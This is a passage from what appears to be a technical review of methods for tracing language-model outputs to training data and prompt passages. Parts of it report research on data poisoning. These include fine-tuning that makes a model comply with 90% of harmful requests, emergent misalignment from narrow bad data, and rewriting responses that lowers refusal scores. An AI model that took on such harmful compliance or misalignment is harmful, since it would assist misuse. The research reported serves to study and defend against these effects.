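The lack of a match doesn't show that a text had no influence, either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which OLMoTrace searched for the source of program code after variables and functions had been renamed. It did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method in mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

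Matches can also fall mostly in parts of an answer that matter less to the investigator. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so some imbalance is expected. Still, these matches do little to explain the model's decisions.

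### How Steerling-8B traces an output

Another approach is to design a model so that its outputs are easier to trace. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that fills in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Guide Labs said the model could trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

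For the prompt, Steerling uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the reference input. Most language models don't learn to treat a zero or padding embedding as a missing word, but Steerling was trained on masked tokens throughout, so it learned to treat a mask as missing information. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token are states the model trained on, although Madsen and colleagues write that the whole path consists of such states. The points between are mixtures that match no text. Masking a whole sentence and scoring the answer again would avoid these mixtures.

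For concepts, Steerling splits the final hidden state $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The $K_i$ are the embeddings of about 33,000 labeled concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and the $U_j$ are those of about 100,000 concepts that the model found without labels. The activations $k_i$ and $u_j$ lie between 0 and 1. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. A token's logit is the dot product of $h$ with that token's output weights, so it is a sum of separate contributions. Here is an invented example for "Berlin":

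| Part of the hidden state | Activation | Embedding · output weights | Contribution to logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled concept: German cities | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Labeled concept: business relocation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unlabeled concept | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Residual | – | – | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

To explain a longer passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions over the tokens. The total is always exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. It would be exact even if the concepts were random, so exactness alone reveals little about them. The scores also don't show why a concept became active, which depends on all the layers below.

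Steerling traces output to training data using a form of representation similarity. The developers cut the corpus into about 11 billion chunks and stored an embedding of each. To trace part of an answer, the software averages Steerling's hidden states over the tokens in that part, uses a small neural network to convert the average into the format of the stored embeddings, and finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings. The compressed index takes 808 gigabytes. At the LoGra settings from the previous section, a gradient index for the same 1.2 trillion tokens would take about 4 petabytes, 5,000 times as much.

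A different model produced the stored embeddings, according to an earlier version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, so the ranking depends partly on which texts that model gives similar embeddings. In one example, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling warns of the risk. The three retrieved texts all have a similarity of 0.96. One describes investing with money borrowed against shares, which matches the topic of the warning but not the advice.

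Madsen and colleagues call this method a proxy for influence and say explicitly that they do not claim the retrieved texts caused the output. The company's posts make stronger claims. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing an output to "specific training documents that shaped it". In one of its examples, the output is a story about a Dr. Sumara in the town of Mathville, and the retrieved texts include a description of a book about a schoolgirl detective and a passage about visiting an old farmer. These texts resemble the story in style, but nothing in the example shows that they shaped it.

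*Prototype Language Models* (2026) presents PRISM, a design that connects training data more closely to the prediction. PRISM predicts each token from a small number of learned prototypes, each associated with a group of similar training examples. Finding the prototypes that contributed to a token doesn't require a separate search, because they are part of the calculation. The largest version, which has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens, performed competitively with ordinary GPT-type models. But a prototype could stay much the same without any one example in its group, so membership in the group doesn't establish that example's effect.

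### The cost in performance

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six open models, which averaged 57.8% and ranged from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, and their training data differed, so the gap does not measure how much the concepts lower the score.

The developers made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the concept parts. They conclude that the concepts make a model perform slightly worse, and that this gap doesn't grow with scale. The largest of these runs with concepts used about 250 times less computation than Steerling, so the conclusion is an extrapolation at Steerling's size. It is plausible because the concept parts make up 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling.

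### Whether the concepts drive the output

Training penalizes Steerling when its concept activations don't match the labels. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that this could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The design partly answers this objection. Removing a concept's term from the final sum changes the logit by exactly that term. But the concept may carry more information than its label suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but the label would mislead the reader. To limit this problem, they replaced some of the predicted activations with the labeled ones during training. A language model rated how well each concept's label fit the words the concept favored, and the average rating was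 about 3.8 out of 5.

Guide Labs also reports that over 84% of the contributions to the output came from concepts, and that removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks. Both results include labeled and unlabeled concepts. In the invented example above, concepts account for 80% of the logit, but labeled concepts account for only 64%. A high figure for all concepts therefore doesn't establish that the output came mainly from labeled ones.

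Changing a concept and observing the text is a more direct test. The developers added concept embeddings to the hidden states of an early version of Steerling and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2. For 72 random concepts, the text scored 1.07 for the intended concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers added them. Further training the model to respond to such changes raised the scores from adding embeddings to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

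Guide Labs also reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29% by suppressing concepts and copying the activations of the reply "I cannot help with that". This shows that the activations can control the output. It is weaker evidence that the concepts are labeled correctly, because copying all the activations of a refusal could produce a refusal even if the labels were wrong.

The only independent test among these is less favorable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling to identify medical emergencies in descriptions of patients. It missed 85 emergencies and caught 47 in the cases written by doctors. They changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency. The best of their main settings corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct answers. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29,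 and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant ($p = 0.84$).

This is evidence against using the concepts to correct errors, but Steerling could hardly do the task to begin with. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the emergencies and 30% of the harmless cases. The concepts may also contribute more than Basu and colleagues infer. They consider the contribution negligible because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, but a few active concepts can account for most of a logit. The remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 labeled concepts that Steerling's later training allows at each position. A better test would use a task that Steerling does well and check whether suppressing a concept removes what its label names and little else.

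## Testing whether the named training examples mattered

Counterfactual retraining means training the model again without the documents that an attribution method identified. This is far too expensive for a large language model, so researchers test attribution methods on small models or short fine-tuning runs.

### Three tests and what they can miss

Fact tracing takes the least computation. Researchers fine-tune a model on documents that state certain facts, ask it about one of the facts, and check whether the method ranks the documents stating that fact at the top. The usual measure is recall, which is 0.7 if ten documents state the fact and seven of them are in the method's top ten. The test assumes that the model learned the fact from those documents, which is wrong if the model already knew the fact or could infer it from other texts. Methods that merely match words can also score well,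 because a document that states a fact usually shares words with a question about it.

Subset retraining avoids that assumption by computing the LDS over models trained on random subsets of the data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes hundreds of training runs, which is feasible only for small models. Redundant documents also make the test less informative. If ten documents state a fact, a random half of the training data leaves out all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. Nearly every model still learns the fact, so the attribution scores have little to predict except noise.

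In a removal test, researchers remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much the answer changes. This comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether the examples mattered. But if a hundred documents state a fact and the test removes only ten, the answer may not change even though the method ranked all ten correctly. If the test removes thousands of documents, the answer may change because the model got worse at the whole topic. A removal test therefore needs to compare the change in the answer with the change after removing the same number of random examples, and with the change in related answers.

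### Noise from the training seed

Because training with a different random seed gives a different model, a retrained model can, by chance, get a fact wrong that the original got right. Yu and colleagues measured this with mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, which they fine-tuned on facts from Wikipedia. They chose 50 facts that the fine-tuned model got right, then repeated the training eight times on the same data with new seeds. The new models got between 80% and 92% of these facts right, averaging 86%.

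Yu and colleagues trained a control model on the full data for every seed and averaged the differences. If they had instead removed some documents, retrained once and compared the result with the original 100%, they would have seen a drop of about 14 percentage points even if the documents had no effect. Park and colleagues made this comparison in their removal test for TRAK.

Variation between training runs is a bigger problem when testing a single answer. A fact that the model has barely learned may be lost in half of all runs, so one retrained model that gets it wrong is weak evidence that the documents mattered. It helps to compare the answer's log-probability across several seeds, with and without the documents in the training data.

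### Invented facts in CATT

The invented facts that Yu and colleagues taught to Qwen3.5-4B belong to the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a fact-tracing test they published in October 2026. It has two tasks:

- **Functions.** Each fact concerns an invented function that always returns the same invented value. For example, f7 always returns v7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The questions have a form that none of these documents contains, such as "The output of f7(67) is".
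- **Routing rules.** Each fact is a rule for sorting objects into two queues. A suitcase with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and one without a red strap to the Cedar queue. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The question describes a new combination of properties and uses a different noun, such as "valise".

Yu and colleagues changed one property of the training data at a time. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each with different wording. In some runs of the function task, they also added an equal number of distractors. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", that copies the question's wording and contains the right value but describes another function.

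These are the recall scores for 50 facts. The last two columns are averages over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, larger projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
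| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01 to 0.02. The recall of TRAK, which compares randomly projected gradients, fell from 0.88 to 0.07 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. Much of this drop comes from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers, the published setting. With 126,976 numbers, recall fell only to 0.51. But the larger projection didn't help against distractors.

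BM25, which only matches words, found nearly everything. The task suits it because a function's name appears only in the documents about that function, and each rule has its own property words. Its success shows the documents contained clear evidence that the gradient methods missed, but BM25 may not do as well on facts without such distinctive words.

### Why the gradients missed the evidence

Yu and colleagues trace the failures to the factor $1-p$, which shrinks the gradient of any training token that the model predicts with high probability $p$. The usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, has this factor and the negative log-odds do not:

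$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

Averaging over the document makes this worse. Suppose five tokens in a 200-token document state the fact, each with a probability of 0.99 and a log-odds score of 10. The other 195 each have a probability of 0.5 and a log-odds score of 0.1. With cross-entropy, the five tokens contribute $5 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ and the others contribute $195 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 9.75$, so the five account for only 5% of the document's score. With log-odds, they account for 72%, or 99% if we also keep only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

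Yu and colleagues tested these two repairs, log-odds and token selection, separately and together. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. For the six methods to which both repairs apply, average recall over all tasks rose by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the gradient dot product).

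| Method | Functions, before and after | With distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

The same analysis explains why distractors hurt the results so much. TRAK multiplies each document's score by its average value of $1-p$. That average was about 0.008 for the documents that stated the facts, which the model had memorized, and about 0.18 for the distractors, so TRAK gave the distractors more than 20 times the weight. Length also matters, because a distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the evidence in a real document much more. With log-odds and no selection of tokens, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.05 when it averaged the token scores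 and 0.85 when it added them.

The repairs may help less outside the benchmark. Each model was trained on its documents between 4 and 200 times, which pushes probabilities close to 1, while pretraining uses most texts only once or a few times. The fine-tuning also damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% for the three fine-tuned models tested. All the answers in CATT are single tokens. On the routing rules, even the repaired methods stayed well below BM25.

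### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test on mT5-small, using facts from Wikipedia. The training set has 1.56 million examples, annotated with the facts they state. They tested 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, matching the number annotated as stating these facts, and retrained the model with up to eight seeds.

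| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the annotated examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK with log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC with log-odds | 44 | 27% |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product with log-odds | 22 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All annotated examples | 9 | 100% |

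Switching to log-odds made a large difference for TRAK, raising the drop from 8 points to 40. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed little here. (Park and colleagues designed TRAK to average over several models, and this test used only one, so TRAK may do better as designed.)

The last two rows are more surprising. Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the examples chosen with TRAK, which included only a quarter of those, lowered it by 40. Some of the influential examples seem to teach the model how to answer a type of question, such as where people were born. Removing the examples chosen with log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types, by 8 to 15 points. For TRAK, accuracy on those other facts fell by 12 points, so most of the 40-point drop was specific to the facts tested. The model had probably also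 partly learned many of the facts in pretraining and needed fine-tuning mainly to recall them.

Fact tracing and removal tests can therefore favor different methods. BM25 found most of the examples that state the facts, but removing them had less effect than removing the examples chosen by any of the log-odds methods. Fact tracing is the better test for choosing a method to find evidence for a claim, and removal tests are better for choosing a method to find what would change the answer.

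### Why earlier benchmarks disagreed

Before CATT, BM25 beat gradient methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks differed in their training data, questions and tasks, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the right documents share distinctive words with the question.

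Jiao and colleagues designed DATE-LM's fact-tracing test to remove this advantage. They replaced names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a consistent but false set of facts. The table shows how much of the supporting evidence each method ranked in its top 50:

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
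| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient dot product | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | – |

Jiao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat simpler ones. On the 8-billion-weight model, the gradient dot product did worse than BM25, and the best gradient method in the table was only 0.1 percentage points ahead of comparing hidden states. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradients, did better than the dot product on all three models.

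Distractors also made attribution less accurate in DATE-LM. In another of its tasks, methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Comparing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B achieved an average precision of 0.99. When Jiao and colleagues added distractors in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, this fell to 0.59, and the score for gradient cosine similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.44. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). The attribution methods confused texts on the same topic that teach opposite behavior.

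The most negative results come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the training example with the highest score was a harmful one:

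| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 97.7% | 96.0% |

DataInf is a fast approximation to influence functions for fine-tuned models. On Llama, the influence methods did no better than choosing at random, which would have succeeded 8% of the time, and two of them did far worse. When the model explained how to commit insider trading, the training example DataInf ranked highest was about recycling paper. The methods did much better when half of the training examples were harmful, and all of them succeeded at matching arithmetic problems to problems of the same kind.

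Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in the weights need not change the model's behavior. The results are strong evidence against the methods tested, but EK-FAC, which did better than the gradient dot product on CATT, was not among them. Gradients shrink on memorized tokens, which might also explain some of the failures, but nobody has rerun these tests with log-odds.

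How well comparing hidden states works also depends on the task. In this experiment, the right examples were the same kind of request as the question, and hidden states represent that similarity well. In CATT, the question looks different from the documents that answer it, and comparing hidden states found almost none of those documents.

### Tracing a trait through an internal direction

Even an accurate attribution of one answer may be too narrow if the concern is a general trait. A threatening answer may mention identity checks and privacy law, and ordinary influence functions then also give credit to texts about those subjects. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, published in February, propose a different target score. They take a direction $v$ in the model's hidden states that represents a trait such as "evil", and measure how strongly the answer $x$ activates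 it:

$$f = v \cdot a_\ell(x),$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC. It estimates how much each training example strengthened the trait in this answer, instead of how much it raised the probability of these particular words.

They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. Vector Filter measures how strongly each training example activates the direction. Projection Difference subtracts from that measure the activation of the response the model would have given before fine-tuning, so an example scores low if it teaches something the model already does. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Vector Filter 57.

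The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or faulty arithmetic, each mixed in equal parts with good examples. They ranked the training examples, retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and had another language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

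Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the scores. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model worse than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, training Qwen on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1, and training it on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive when the training topic was close to the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on faulty arithmetic, where nothing in the text sounds evil. Starting from one bad answer worked about as well as starting from five.

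In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter, the simplest method, did best here, but its evil score was only 1.5 points lower than with all the data, on a 100-point scale, and some of that difference may come from training on less data.

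### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues found much weaker effects from removing examples. They studied whether models admit that they can't answer a question, such as when AI will take over the world. Their target score was the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples, then selected the 1,600 predicted to encourage this behavior most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most.

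They then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the order of the data fixed. In some runs they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept the instructions but replaced the responses, either with statements such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question" or with eager agreement.

Deleting and doubling had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions when the new responses were refusals:

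| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The models also declined a few more questions they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% when the discouraging examples were rewritten.

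The results for safety were similar. OLMo2-7B originally scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Replacing the responses in the most encouraging examples with agreement lowered the score to 0.42, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.63. Deleting the most encouraging examples lowered it only to 0.83, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.81. Replacing responses with refusals raised the HarmBench score to 0.86 but lowered the score on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal, although replacing responses with agreement lowered the XSTest score just as much.

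The failure of deletion doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues built datasets in which half of the examples were bad and caused the trait, and they removed large parts of those datasets. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of a general dataset in which many other examples probably taught the same behavior, so deleting the selected examples might do little even if the ranking were correct. But an influence function predicts the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight, so the failure of reweighting is still evidence against using its scores to predict the effect of changing the data.

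The success of rewriting is weaker evidence for attribution than it may seem. A rewritten response has a different gradient, so its effect doesn't show that the original response caused anything. Many of the selected examples were themselves questions without an answer, which are natural places to teach a model to decline. Luo and colleagues also used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the other three models, and it generally worked much better than random selection. This is useful for anyone who wants to edit training data without computing gradients for a large model, but it suggests that the ranking partly reflects what the examples are about, regardless of which model is trained on them.

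## Telling prompt evidence from learned knowledge

Removing a passage from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the model already learned the fact that a passage states, its answer barely changes without the passage, and the passage scores near zero even though it fully supports the answer. In these invented examples, the answer is always "Berlin":

| Passage | Question | Probability with passage | Probability without | Drop in log-probability |
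|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office moved to Berlin in May. | Where is the office? | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | What is the capital of Germany? | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| The office has forty staff. | Where is the office? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The sentence about the capital states the answer and the sentence about the staff is irrelevant, yet their scores are almost the same.

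Two passages that repeat each other cause a similar problem, but we can remove both and see the probability fall. Changing the prompt doesn't remove a fact from the weights. "Berlin" has a probability of 0.97 with no passage, so every method that compares prompts with and without passages, including leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite, can divide only 0.02 among the passages.

The score of 0.02 is a correct prediction, since the model would still answer "Berlin" without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call such scores unintuitive, not wrong. But the score doesn't show how the model produced the original answer. The model may have copied "Berlin" from the passage and would have recalled it only if the passage had been missing.

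Trinh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks about a command in an old version of pandas, a data-analysis library. The prompt contains the right page of the documentation, but the page gets a low score because the model had already learned the command. Software that discards low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence the programmer needs to check the answer.

### Attribution before and after training on the same material

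In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues studied this effect by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on cybersecurity texts. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any passages in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42% to 77% and Qwen3-8B's from 54% to 97%.

Their benchmark has 1,987 questions, each with six passages. Three come from the fine-tuning texts and three from related texts that the fine-tuning left out. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which scores prompt tokens by how close their hidden states are to those of the answer. They used four measures:

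- **Base-model context attribution score (BCS).** This tests a method's top $k$ passages on the model before fine-tuning. Let $U$ be the share of the accuracy gain from all six passages that the top $k$ provide alone, and $R$ the share that disappears when only those $k$ are missing. The score is $\sqrt{U \cdot R}$.
- **Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC).** This compares a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks. Identical rankings score 1.
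- **Attribution preservation score (APS).** This is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC.
- **Source separation precision (SSP).** This is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as coming from the fine-tuning texts or from the other texts. Guessing scores 0.5.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B with $k = 1$:

| Method | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
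| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.36 to 0.43, only slightly above the average of about 0.32 for two random orders of six passages. The earlier rankings therefore reveal little about the later ones. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning, as we would expect if learned knowledge hides the effect of removing passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, because they don't depend on the answer's probability. The study compares each model only with its version before fine-tuning, so other effects of fine-tuning may have caused some of the reordering.

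Trinh and colleagues count low agreement as a failure because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But if the goal is to find out what would happen without the passage, the scores should change, because the model now depends on the passage less. These two views define "contribute" differently, and no experiment can settle which definition is right.

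No method could separate the two origins. The best SSP was 0.52, and no other score threshold would have helped. But the test was nearly impossible to pass. It used only questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages, so removing either kind of passage would usually change little. The labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. The result does show that a low score can't distinguish a passage the model already learned from one it never needed.

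### Detecting memory from internal states

Even if the answer stays the same without the passage, the computation behind it may change. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look for such changes as follows:

1. Run the model with and without the passage, and record the hidden state at the last token in each layer.
2. Subtract one hidden state from the other.
3. Reduce the difference in each selected layer to one number, its component along the direction in which these differences vary most.
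4. Train a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

The classifier's accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that it gives a random training passage a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, while methods that use only the passage's probability reached at most 0.60. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the classifier's AUC was 0.84 to 0.97 across three models. On MIMIR, another benchmark, it was 0.49 to 0.55, close to guessing.

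Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify the source of an answer, because a passage in the prompt may also have been in the training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method can't certify which source any one answer came from.

The high scores may not even reflect memory. WikiMIA's training passages come from older Wikipedia pages than its unseen ones, so dates and vocabulary distinguish the two groups. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier on word counts alone, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's training passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, and its AUC on BookMIA was 0.91. A classifier that reads hidden states could use the same clues, because only one of the two runs contains the passage, so the difference between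 them still reflects the passage's content. Yu and colleagues repeated their test with unseen passages on similar topics, which changed the AUC by at most 0.06, but this doesn't control for differences in date.

They attribute the failure on MIMIR to a flaw in the benchmark, saying that its training and unseen texts come from different collections. But that difference should have made the texts easier to tell apart. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also contradicts their description, since it describes the unseen texts as test samples from the Pile, the same collection as the training texts. A more likely explanation is that little signal remains when the two groups are similar. MIMIR is also a hard test because many of its unseen texts share phrases with the training texts.

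In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoid the first problem by training a linear classifier on answers whose source they controlled. They tested whether a model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The classifier learned to tell recall from reading using the model's hidden states.

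The classifier reached an F1 score of up to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it. The classifier also attributed 92% of answers to memory when the prompt contained an unrelated passage, so it doesn't simply detect that a passage is present. It did worse, at 0.72, when the passage mentioned the right answer in an unrelated statement.

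When the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it, the classifier attributed 87% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models mostly rely on the passage in such cases. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true source of these answers, and the classifier was trained only on cases with one available source. The 87% is therefore the least certain of their figures, although it concerns the case we most want to understand.

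### What a model's report of its source depends on

We can also ask the model whether its answer came from the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply. They gave four OLMo and Qwen models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked for the source of each answer. When asked for the capital of France and given "The capital of France is Paris.", a model answers "Paris" and reports the document as its source. Given "Snow melted slowly on the hills." instead, it also answers "Paris" but reports its own knowledge.

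After each answer, but before asking for its source, Afendulev and colleagues changed some of the attention keys and values that the model had stored. The results were the same for all four models:

| Change to the stored state | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a document that stated a false answer, which the model had given | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the model's answer | 0% |
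| Replace the state of the question and answer with that from a run that reported the other source | 100% |

After each replacement, the model could quote the new document, so the edit had worked. In the transplants, the document stayed the same and the wording of the question and answer was identical in both runs. The model's report therefore depends on a trace that forms while it processes the question and writes the answer, not just on rereading the document or checking the answer against its learned knowledge. The pattern was nearly as strong with Wikipedia paragraphs, where transplants changed 97% to 100% of reports.

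The trace is also somewhat connected to which source the model uses. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues found that shifting the stored values along a particular direction changed the report. When they shifted the values along that direction while the model was answering, 51% to 85% of answers switched between the document's claim and the learned fact, even though the instructions favored the original source.

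None of this establishes that the reports are accurate. The experiments included only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report. The trace may also record only that a relevant document was available. In the example about France, the model reports the document as its source, although it gives the same answer without the document. A model's report is therefore weak evidence when either the prompt or learned knowledge would be enough to produce the answer.

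### Altering the passage

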